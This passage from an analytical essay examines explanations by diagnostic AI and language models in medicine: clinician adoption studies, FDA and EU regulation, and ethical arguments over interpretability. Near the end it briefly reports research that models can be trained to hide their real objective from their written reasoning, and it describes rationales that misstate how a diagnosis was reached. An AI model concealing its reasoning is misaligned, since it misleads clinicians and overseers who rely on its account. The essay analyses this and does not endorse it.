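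Different readers may also want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, such as how a clot travels from the leg to the lungs. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. One such explanation might be that the model would have ranked a heart attack first if the patient's calf had been normal.

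### Trainees who use models they have caught making errors

Clinicians do not seem to need much trust in these systems to use them. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Eight used AI daily and seven used it several times a week, most often to get ideas for a differential diagnosis. Yet 12 of the 17 had encountered false or contradictory answers, including invented references.

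The trainees coped by checking the model's answers. Twelve compared them with guidelines or reference works they already knew, and nine relied on their own knowledge to spot mistakes. Only six checked the sources the model cited, and six questioned the model further. Trainees therefore typically tested the diagnosis against something outside the rationale. This is sensible, but one trainee pointed out that noticing an error takes some knowledge. Three admitted that an answer had come close to strongly influencing them.

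The trainees' choice of tools offers limited evidence on whether good sourcing attracts users. They mostly used ChatGPT and the AI in Amboss, a medical reference work, which bases its answers on Amboss's own curated content. Three trainees had more confidence in curated tools. Three others found general models faster or more helpful, and one of them thought Amboss itself was great but its AI was far less mature than ChatGPT.

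These doctors were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. The researchers contacted 48 trainees who had shown interest at seminars and interviewed 17 of them. The counts also come from open conversation, so a trainee who did not mention checking sources may still do it.

### A hospital assistant in Brussels

Usage records show how often people use a system without relying on what they report. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built into its record system. It runs on the hospital's own server and uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on the patient's file, local procedures and medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

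Clinicians mostly used the assistant to find and summarise information, and seldom for diagnostic reasoning. In workshops before the launch, physicians had asked above all for easier access to information, so the hospital designed the assistant for that. Its use is therefore good evidence that clinicians will take up a language model, but not that they want one to write reasons for a diagnosis. A summary of a patient's file is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because the facts are in the record.

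Use can vary a lot even when the system stays much the same. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations, or about 17 each. After the wider launch, users averaged 14 or 15 conversations over five months, or about three a month. Two likely reasons for the drop are unrelated to the quality of the explanations. Some users presumably started late in that period, and the pilot physicians were probably more enthusiastic.

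Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or patient outcomes. They attribute sustained use to placing the assistant inside the record system and protecting privacy. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group using a separate app.

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, the search-based product whose citations Lotan and colleagues audited, has the largest reported use by doctors of any language-model product. The company reported about 18 million consultations in the United States in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. According to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, it told NBC News that about 65% of American doctors used OpenEvidence in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. By June, Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenEvidence* put the volume at 30 million questions in a month.

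Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) gives a figure of 650,000 American users, so the April figure comes to about 42 encounters per doctor, or between one and two a day. That would make the chatbot a routine part of the job for many of them.

Nearly all of these numbers come from the company, which has said that more than 40% of American physicians use OpenEvidence daily. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* notes that nobody has published how the company defines or samples "daily use", but adds that independent survey data confirm the figure. Two other outside sources measure different things. An independent study of more than 1,000 physicians, reported by MedCity News (2026), found that OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of their reported AI use, which is different from the share of physicians who use it. Among members of the physician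 network Sermo, 60% had at least heard of OpenEvidence, and 21% in a poll described it as a useful tool for supporting decisions.

The Sermo figures look low compared with the company's, perhaps because they are older or because Sermo's members are a different mix of doctors. Many American doctors probably use OpenEvidence, but neither source can confirm the company's 65%.

The reputation of the cited journals may partly explain the product's appeal to clinicians. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, told MedCity News that clinicians appreciate its partnerships with sources they already trust, such as JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may well be right. If he is, the journals' reputation would attract clinicians whether or not the cited paper supports the sentence beside it. A doctor who sees a famous journal's name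 and reads no further gains confidence without checking the claim. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of their sources from physicians to rule out this influence.

### Speed, price and permission

Other attractions, such as quick replies, could explain OpenEvidence's growth even if citations contributed nothing. Nadler, quoted in eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*, estimates that a doctor would need nine hours a day to keep up with the top ten journals and new guidelines. His estimate is a sales pitch, but doctors really are short of time. Stopping to read citations may even slow them down.

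The product is also free, because drug and device companies pay for advertisements. American doctors can sign up with the identification number the government issues to licensed providers. The market analysts at Sacra think free access drove growth by letting doctors avoid slow hospital purchasing. The German trainees also mostly used free apps on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no AI built into their systems. However good its explanations are, a product that a hospital has to buy faces further obstacles, including budgets, security reviews and regulatory status.

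Some doctors turn to a model because no colleague is available. One German trainee said that in hospital you can call the senior physician, but in general practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI. A clear rationale might make the model a better substitute for a colleague, but these doctors have a reason to use it even without one.

Fear of blame may discourage clinicians from using these systems. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) start from the observation that physicians feel legally as well as ethically responsible for what happens to patients. They interviewed 10 physicians about the errors they expect from medical AI. A physician worried about blame may want an explanation she can put in the record, which is a different purpose from checking whether the diagnosis is right.

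Doctors who open a program can still disregard its advice. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes an experiment in which British general practitioners saw a cancer risk estimate from an algorithm called QCancer. Their inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The few reversals don't necessarily reflect distrust, since doctors have no reason to change a decision that the estimate supports. The decisions that did change moved closer to clinical guidelines. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of how much each factor contributed to the estimate did not improve doctors' trust.

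### Changing the explanation and measuring later use

The experiments that vary the explanation mostly measure only ratings or immediate decisions. For instance, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* gave 63 surgeons and physicians one of three kinds of explanation for advice on ordering blood before surgery. Over six written cases, it measured their acceptance of the advice, their trust and their satisfaction. These measures cover the first and last meanings of adoption, but not whether clinicians would choose to use the program again. The figures from Brussels and OpenEvidence cover months of real use but don't compare different kinds of explanation.

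A hospital with an assistant like the one in Brussels could connect the two by randomly assigning departments to different rationales for the same diagnoses, while keeping the model, speed and screen layout the same. For the breathless patient, one department would see sentence 4, which uses the calf finding to distinguish embolism from other possible diagnoses, while another would see only that embolism can cause breathlessness and chest pain. The hospital would then count how often doctors used the assistant again over several months, especially after the model had been wrong. If Rahman and colleagues are right, any difference in the first weeks would shrink as doctors learned how reliable the model was.

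An explanation that leads clinicians to use a system more is not necessarily a better one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an experiment in which therapists and laypeople saw an AI's output with either feature-importance scores or counterfactual explanations. The counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with the scores, but both groups rated the scores higher for usefulness, trust and intention to use. A developer who chose the explanation users preferred would therefore have chosen the one that led to more over-reliance on wrong outputs.

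## What the law requires a clinician to be able to review

American developers have a legal reason to show clinicians the basis for a diagnosis. Software intended to help diagnose disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempted some decision-support software, on conditions that include a clinician being able to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

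### The four criteria

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it interprets that section. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as ECG leads.
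2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

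A program that worked from the breathless patient's record could meet the first two. Her heart rate of 112 is a single measurement, which counts as medical information, whereas a continuous trace would be a pattern. The program could use a radiologist's report of her CT scan, but it would be a device if it analysed the scan itself or sent its recommendations to the patient instead of her doctor.

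A program that fails a criterion can still be sold, but as a device subject to the FDA's usual oversight, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Exempt software doesn't need that review, so an exemption is not evidence that the FDA has examined the program's rationales.

The review criterion also concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so an American product could meet it even if its users, like most of the German trainees, did not check the sources it cited.

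### What the clinician should receive

The FDA (2026) issued its current guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information so they can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers may take another approach if it still allows this review. The table applies the recommendations to the breathless patient.

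| Recommended information | Example for this patient | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | The program helps doctors assess adults with breathlessness or chest pain | Developer |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Press along the deep veins of the leg, because swelling alone earns no Wells points | Developer |
| A plain description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results | How accurate the program was in patients with a suspected embolism, and who those patients were | Developer |
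| Relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing or unexpected | She has a swollen, tender calf, and her record contains no ECG result | Language model, with checks against the record |

The four-sentence rationale supplies much of the patient-specific information. Sentence 1 lists the patient's findings, and sentence 4 explains why embolism ranks above the other diagnoses. Sentence 3 compares her score with a guideline's cut-off. The FDA gives matching patient data to guideline criteria as an example of how to show the logic behind a recommendation. But sentence 3 reports only the total score, so her doctor cannot see that three of the nine points come from a judgement about other diagnoses. The rationale also leaves out what is unknown. A language model could fix both problems by listing the score's items and the missing tests.

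The software could not reliably describe its own development. If a doctor asked how it had been validated, it might well produce a convincing paragraph, but she would need the developer's study results to check it. Some developers would also struggle to describe the development fully, because a company that builds a product on another firm's language model may not know what text that model was trained on. Yet the FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data represent their patients, and it expects adequate background information even when the software is complex or proprietary. The company could at least test the finished product on patients with suspected embolism and publish the results.

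One of the FDA's examples shows how a well-documented program can still fail. The program suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling states the purpose, users and patients. The decision is not urgent. The FDA would nevertheless treat it as a device, because the clinician cannot see:

- which information from the patient's record it considered
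- whether the development and validation data were independent, and which patients they covered
- which key variables influenced its recommendations.

The FDA advises developers to first show clinicians the information that matters most to the decision, and to make further detail available, so that clinicians are not overloaded.

### Why urgency could disqualify this case

A program intended for patients like this one might fail the review criterion no matter how good its rationale was. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

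Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, and software that uses ECG reports and blood test results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A program that searches an emergency record for signs of a pulmonary embolism would probably also be a device, because it does much the same thing and NICE advises an immediate scan for a patient with this woman's score.

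A doctor could read the four sentences in less than a minute, but checking them would take longer because she would have to examine the calf, recalculate the score and look for signs of a dissection. The FDA does not say how much time a doctor must have for this checking. A similar program for outpatients who have been breathless for months would have a much better claim to the exemption, even if its rationales were no better.

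### Single recommendations and the changes from 2022

The FDA has long held that a specific diagnosis or instruction fails the third criterion, because it directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. In its 2026 guidance, which follows its 2022 guidance, the agency keeps that interpretation but does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This enforcement discretion is the agency's current policy and does not change the statute.

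One of the new examples describes software that closely resembles a diagnostic language model in what it does. The software suggests a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The clinician reviews and finalises the result.

The rationale for the breathless patient ranks embolism above two other diagnoses, which the FDA accepts as a prioritised list. Sentence 3 fits less easily, because "she needs a CT scan" is a single instruction. The developer could argue that a score of 9 leaves only one appropriate next step. But the FDA allows a single recommendation on that ground only if the software meets the other criteria, and it probably would not, because her case is urgent.

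According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 6 January version also removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, and added language on urgency to the review criterion. At least one old reference remained, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January correction deleted one such reference, but several of the FDA's examples still cite urgency in connection with both criteria.

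Lawyers differ on how much the FDA's updates matter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes them as incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. Developers have gained a lot if their software names one diagnosis in a non-urgent case, but very little if it is for emergencies.

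### A reviewable basis need not be a faithful one

The FDA's recommendations do not mention faithfulness to the model's computation. The review criterion is meant to let the doctor check the rationale and reach her own conclusion, and she could do that with each of the four sentences even if the model had taken its diagnosis from a referral letter.

The mammogram example comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because the FDA objects that the clinician cannot learn which variables influenced the recommendations. On a strict reading, the referral letter was such a variable and the rationale should have mentioned it. But the FDA does not recommend ablation or any other test of whether the variables listed in a rationale are the ones that changed the program's answer. It suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which could show whether clinicians understand a rationale but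 not whether it is faithful.

### Decision support inside health records

Separate federal rules cover software that stores health records, and their main transparency requirement for AI is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for this software. According to ONC's *Health Data Technology and Interoperability Certification Program*, the programme reaches more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

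Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and its known risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

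ONC removed both requirements in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the rule by the congressional auditor GAO, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirements still apply in early December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still removed the model card as proposed.

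According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency removed the requirement because clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The agency also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Both sides may be right about who read the cards. A hospital that wants the same information after 28 December will have to require it in its contract.

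The cards described a tool in general and did not have to explain any one patient's diagnosis. Losing them therefore affects the information in the first three rows of the table, which a language model cannot supply. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's device review. This slightly overstates the case, because a tool must let clinicians review its basis to stay outside device regulation, and the FDA recommends much of the same information for that purpose. But those recommendations are not binding, and the FDA does not check exempt software before hospitals buy it.

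### The European Union

The EU has no similar exemption for software that clinicians can review. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software intended to inform a diagnosis. These requirements may not apply to a general chatbot if its developer does not intend it for medical use, even though doctors use it that way.

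These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links the later date to section A of the Act's Annex I, where the 2024 text lists the two medical device regulations. Device law already applies, so a diagnostic program still needs the usual assessment before sale.

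Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its "deployer", here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The instructions must also cover any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". These requirements are similar to the FDA's recommendations, except that they will be binding.

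Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses. The breathless patient's doctor would have to be free to reject the embolism diagnosis and know enough about the program to judge when she should. Neither article requires the four sentences to describe the model's computation faithfully.

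Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in hiring or education, so it does not extend to a diagnostic program that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

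Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients. If such a program gave the breathless woman a low priority and she waited for hours with a clot in her lungs, she could have a right to an explanation once the rules apply. The hospital might tell her that the program had rated her non-urgent and that a nurse had accepted the rating after seeing a normal oxygen level. That would describe the program's role and the main elements of the decision, even if nobody at the hospital knew why the program had rated her that way.

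## The argument that interpretability is necessary for clinical use

American law exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Some ethicists go further and argue that clinicians should not use a diagnostic system unless they can find out the reasons for its output. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) call explainability a necessary characteristic of AI in clinical use in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* extends the concern to large language models, which clinicians may see as "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can follow.

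For a model that writes rationales, the argument runs as follows:

1. A clinician should act on a diagnosis only if she can judge whether it is right for the patient in front of her.
2. To judge it, she needs access to the reasons for it.
3. The model's rationale gives her that access.
4. Therefore, she should not use the model without an adequate rationale.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because it requires a rationale to be the only way to learn the reasons for a diagnosis, and the third premise makes it only one way. If a program printed "pulmonary embolism" and nothing else, the doctor could still press the breathless patient's calf, calculate the Wells score and order the scan. Defenders therefore have to explain what a rationale provides that the doctor's own examination does not. Their answers concern the doctor's responsibility, the patient's right to object, and errors that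 nobody can detect from the diagnosis alone.

### Responsibility for the decision

Amann and colleagues argue that a doctor cannot properly take responsibility for what happens to her patient if she simply has to trust a program's output. To treat a patient well, she must adapt general advice to that person, so she needs to know which factors the advice was based on. Otherwise she may slip into defensive medicine, following the program so that nobody can question her afterwards.

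The difficulty is greatest when doctor and program disagree. For example, a doctor may suspect a strained chest muscle when the program ranks pulmonary embolism first. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes what the philosopher Krishnan calls the reconciliation problem, in which a clinician supposedly has no rational way to settle such a disagreement without the system's reasons. If the program lists a tender calf as a reason, the doctor may realise that she never examined the leg. If it gives no reasons, she can still weigh its record of accuracy against her own or look for more evidence.

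Amann and colleagues acknowledge that physicians will rarely have time to analyse why they disagree with a system. They conclude that an output without an explanation is not enough. The lack of time is also a problem for their own proposal, since an explanation takes time to read and check.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a company can profit from a model without being responsible for the quality of individual predictions, and so has less reason to be careful. She wants models whose whole calculation a person can follow, rather than better explanations of black boxes. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests prohibiting the use of a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

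The Wells score is an interpretable model of this kind. Under Rudin's rule, a company could not sell an opaque program that only estimated the probability of embolism unless it was more accurate than such scores. But the Wells score cannot read a long hospital record and suggest a differential diagnosis for any complaint. No interpretable model appears to do that as well as a language model, so the rule would probably permit a language model for that task.

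Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Her claim is harder to support for language models. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to make them more transparent by forcing most of their internal connections to zero. The resulting models are easier to analyse but perform worse, and matching the performance of ordinary models would currently require impractically large ones.

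### The patient's right to contest a diagnosis

Patients may also want to object to a diagnosis, and they cannot do so effectively if they know only that a computer produced it. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, propose that "explainable" should mean "contestable". They list 13 pieces of information that a patient could ask for. The table groups these by what the breathless patient might contest and shows how far the four-sentence rationale would help her.

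| What she could contest | What she could ask | Answer in the four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | What types of data the program used, and where they came from | Her findings, but not their source |
| Possible bias | What data trained the program, who labelled the data, and how anyone tested for bias | None |
| The program's performance | How accurate it is, and how anyone measured that; which findings led to the diagnosis, what the alternatives are, and what would change the result | Findings and two alternatives, but no probabilities and nothing about what would change the result |
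| The division of labour | What the program did, what the staff did, and who is responsible | None |

A later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), expands the list to 14 items. Ploug and Holm would have staff tell every patient only that AI advice played a part, and they expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation.

They present contestability as a weaker demand than full explainability, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's calculations, and they say it doesn't reduce accuracy. Most items on the list do only require good records. But they understate how hard it is for a language model to report two of them: the findings that led to the diagnosis and the conditions that would change it. Suppose the model took "pulmonary embolism" from a referral letter and then wrote a rationale about the calf. A patient who relied on that rationale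 to contest the diagnosis might ask someone to examine her leg again, when she should have asked how the letter's author reached the diagnosis.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, are more sceptical about what explanations can do for patients. They imagine a patient who is surprised by her diagnosis because her neighbour had the same symptoms but a different disease. She wants to know why she has this disease and not the other one. Feature scores and heatmaps seldom answer that, since they show what counted towards one result without comparing it with another. A language model can give that comparison in writing. Sentence 4 of the rationale explains why embolism is more likely than acute coronary syndrome in the breathless patient, although the model may not have made that comparison when it chose its answer.

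In the same paper, Ploug and Holm conclude that an explanation from one of these methods will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result. Those grounds usually concern something else, such as a commercial interest behind the program or staff who were not trained to use it. In some cases the remedy may be a second opinion. The right to contest is therefore a weak argument for requiring a rationale, though a good one for keeping records and telling patients about them.

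A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis may also leave the patient with little choice but to accept it. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows a recommendation she does not understand and the patient follows the doctor. A verifiable rationale would help even if it were unfaithful, because the doctor could explain the evidence for an embolism in her own words.

### Finding hidden errors and bias

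A model can be accurate for a bad reason. Amann and colleagues describe a model, built by researchers at Mount Sinai hospital, that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays but performed far worse when they applied it elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients. Use of that machine was a sign that a patient was very ill, but gave no information about the patient's lungs. Rudin, discussing the same research, says that the network was picking up the word "portable" in the images.

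Both use the case to argue that researchers need to see what a model relies on. Rudin, who generally opposes after-the-fact explanations, concedes that one would have exposed the problem. She may be too optimistic, since Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which such explanations could fail to reveal a model's reliance on irrelevant patterns.

Testing the model at other hospitals revealed a problem even without an explanation. An explanation might have shown what the problem was, and could have done so before anyone used the model on patients elsewhere. Explanations are therefore useful to developers, but they are not the only safeguard.

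The risk of bias strengthens the argument for interpretability. Ploug and Holm cite a study of a widely used prediction algorithm that was biased against Black patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Amann and colleagues argue that explainability can help developers and clinicians find such bias early, for instance by showing that a model gives weight to a suspicious feature.

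This argument depends on faithfulness far more than the arguments from responsibility and contestation do. A language model that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine would be unlikely to write "the patient is high-risk because of the label on the image". It might instead describe a shadow on the lung, and that plausible rationale could make the error harder to find than if the model had given no rationale.

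### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The premise that a clinician must be able to judge each diagnosis for herself seems too strict by the standards of the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments help patients justifies their use.

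A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a diagnostic model has been right about real patients and worry much less about whether it gives good reasons.

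In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that black boxes pose less of a problem for medical knowledge than many scholars believe. In their account, computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result without knowing how the algorithm works, if there is good evidence that it is reliable.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but distinguish being justified in believing a result from being ethically justified in acting on it. The distinction matters for the breathless patient. Her doctor might reasonably believe a program that is right about embolism 95 times out of 100, but whether to start blood thinners without a scan also depends on what happens in the other five cases. If one of those patients has an aortic dissection, the drugs could kill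 that patient. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, take up a worry shared by several critics, that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

The comparison with aspirin supports using a model that nobody fully understands, but not accepting a diagnosis without evidence about the patient. A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know how it works, just as she may not know how the model works, but she knows why she is giving the drug to this patient, who has a headache and no stomach ulcer.

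A laboratory test is a closer parallel. Amann and colleagues note that doctors understand in general how such tests work but cannot explain an individual result. A doctor who receives a D-dimer result relies on evidence about how often the test is right and on knowing which patients it suits. Amann and colleagues argue, however, that AI can often do better by showing which features mattered for one patient, and that doctors and patients should be given an explanation, as an ethical obligation, where one is possible.

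With that reply, they give up part of their case. In their discussion of the law, they accept that performance can be sufficient where explanation is not possible. They are then arguing that developers should explain what they can, which is much easier to defend than a ban on every system that cannot explain its results. This position resembles Rudin's rule, which also allows a black box when there is no equally good alternative.

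The appeal to reliability also has a practical weakness. Doctors accept aspirin because of its long record in patients, whereas most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. Anyone who wants to replace explanations with evidence of reliability needs evidence from the kind of clinic where the model will be used.

### The patient who is not average

Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that even excellent average performance leaves uncertainty about an individual patient, for both language models and older classifiers. They imagine a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which means it flags 95% of the people who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not.

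Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The program correctly flags 95 of them, but it also flags 90 of the 900 who do not have it. Only 51% of the 185 flagged patients have pneumonia, and a doctor cannot tell from the program's accuracy figures whether her patient is one of them.

Toma and Yusupov accept that a model can estimate a probability for a particular patient, but they object that population statistics cannot provide the certainty that a diagnostic decision often requires. That standard is too high, because doctors rarely have certainty either and a rationale would not supply it. Explanations also help with only some mistakes. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that explanations mostly help to resolve systematic errors, such as those from biased training data, and that random errors are much harder to spot.

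A better version of the argument concerns patients unlike those the model was tested on. Toma and Yusupov give the example of children's wrists, which look different from adults' on X-rays because they have growth plates, the soft areas where bones lengthen. Classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists. An average accuracy of 95% across all patients would then be badly misleading for a child.

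The breathless patient would be an exception of this sort if her blood pressure differed between her arms, and a rationale that mentioned the difference would alert her doctor. But Toma and Yusupov also describe a safeguard that needs no rationale, a second program that warns the clinician when a patient's features are far from those in the training data. Such a program might miss some unusual patients, and the doctor would not know from its warning what to look for. Still, unusual patients are a reason to want some check on the individual case, and an explanation is only one way to provide it.

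A more defensible first premise would be that a clinician should act on a diagnosis only if she has good grounds to think it is right for this patient. Those grounds could come from the patient's findings, the model's tested record on similar patients, or both.

### Explanations written after the result

The premise that a rationale gives access to a model's reasons has drawn the most criticism. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) and Babic and colleagues (2021) argued against after-the-fact explanations in medicine, mainly heatmaps and feature scores. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the central objection is that these methods only approximate how the original model reached its output. Babic and colleagues call the result "fool's gold" because it makes users feel they understand the model when they don't. In one experiment, explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even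 for untrained models.

Rudin goes further and argues that such explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If it matched the model 90% of the time, it would be wrong in 10% of cases, and the user would not know which ones.

An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model produced it. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in the American data she discusses, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. It would then "explain" a prediction by a factor that the first model never used.

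Her other example is a pair of heatmaps made from the same picture. One is meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they highlight almost the same areas. The rationale that cited only breathlessness, chest pain and a fast heart rate had the same fault, because those findings also fit other diagnoses.

Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong is too strong, because an explanation can leave out details and still be accurate about what it includes. Even Barez and colleagues do not ask a faithful account to include every internal calculation. The serious evidence against language-model rationales comes from experiments with hints and altered case details, in which the rationales often omitted something that had changed the answer.

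The older objection that an explanation is an approximation made by a separate program does not always apply to language models, because a chain of thought can help produce the answer, especially on hard tasks. But a rationale written after the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached it than a heatmap is. Software at least calculates a heatmap from the model's workings, whereas a model can write a justification without measuring anything about how it reached its answer.

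Ghassemi and colleagues raise a separate objection, which would apply even to a perfect explanation. Knowing how a model arrived at an output does not establish that anyone should accept it. An accurate explanation might show that a model ruled out embolism because the patient's heart was beating fast, and a doctor would have good reason to reject that conclusion, since a fast heart rate can be a sign of embolism. *Data over dialogue* (2025) similarly argues that the whole field's focus on explanation has led it to neglect justification.

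Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being an exact account, just as scientists learn from models and idealisations that are literally false. They cite a study in which people who saw after-the-fact explanations became better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone, and more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

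These are good reasons not to dismiss such explanations, but each result covers only one method and one task. Other results count against the explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps did not protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, and physicians who used CORA gave up right answers more often when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Access to reasons can make a clinician's judgement worse, so the argument's conclusion has to depend on the qualifier "adequate".

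### Are doctors held to the same standard?

One objection is that it is unfair to demand more from a model than medicine demands from doctors, whose explanations are often partly after the fact. An experienced physician may recognise an embolism within seconds and only then assemble the reasons for the notes. Hatherley and colleagues observe that people rely on experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence.

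Ploug and Holm partly agree. They see no difference that would justify a double standard, and think patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis as well. The questions would differ, since it makes no sense to ask what data set trained a doctor. But both doctors and AI systems should have to provide the information a patient needs to object.

Barez and colleagues argue for holding language models to a higher standard than people, for three reasons. First, people can cross-examine a human expert in a critical field using direct evidence, such as official documents and licences, but users often accept a chain of thought without any such check. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its written reasoning, whereas people are not normally trained to hide their thoughts. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internal workings, but doing the same to a person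 would be an unacceptable intrusion.

The cross-examination argument is mainly a reason to check the rationale. A doctor can compare its four sentences with the record and the guideline, just as she could question a colleague about them. If the problem is that users skip this check, a more faithful rationale will not make them do it.

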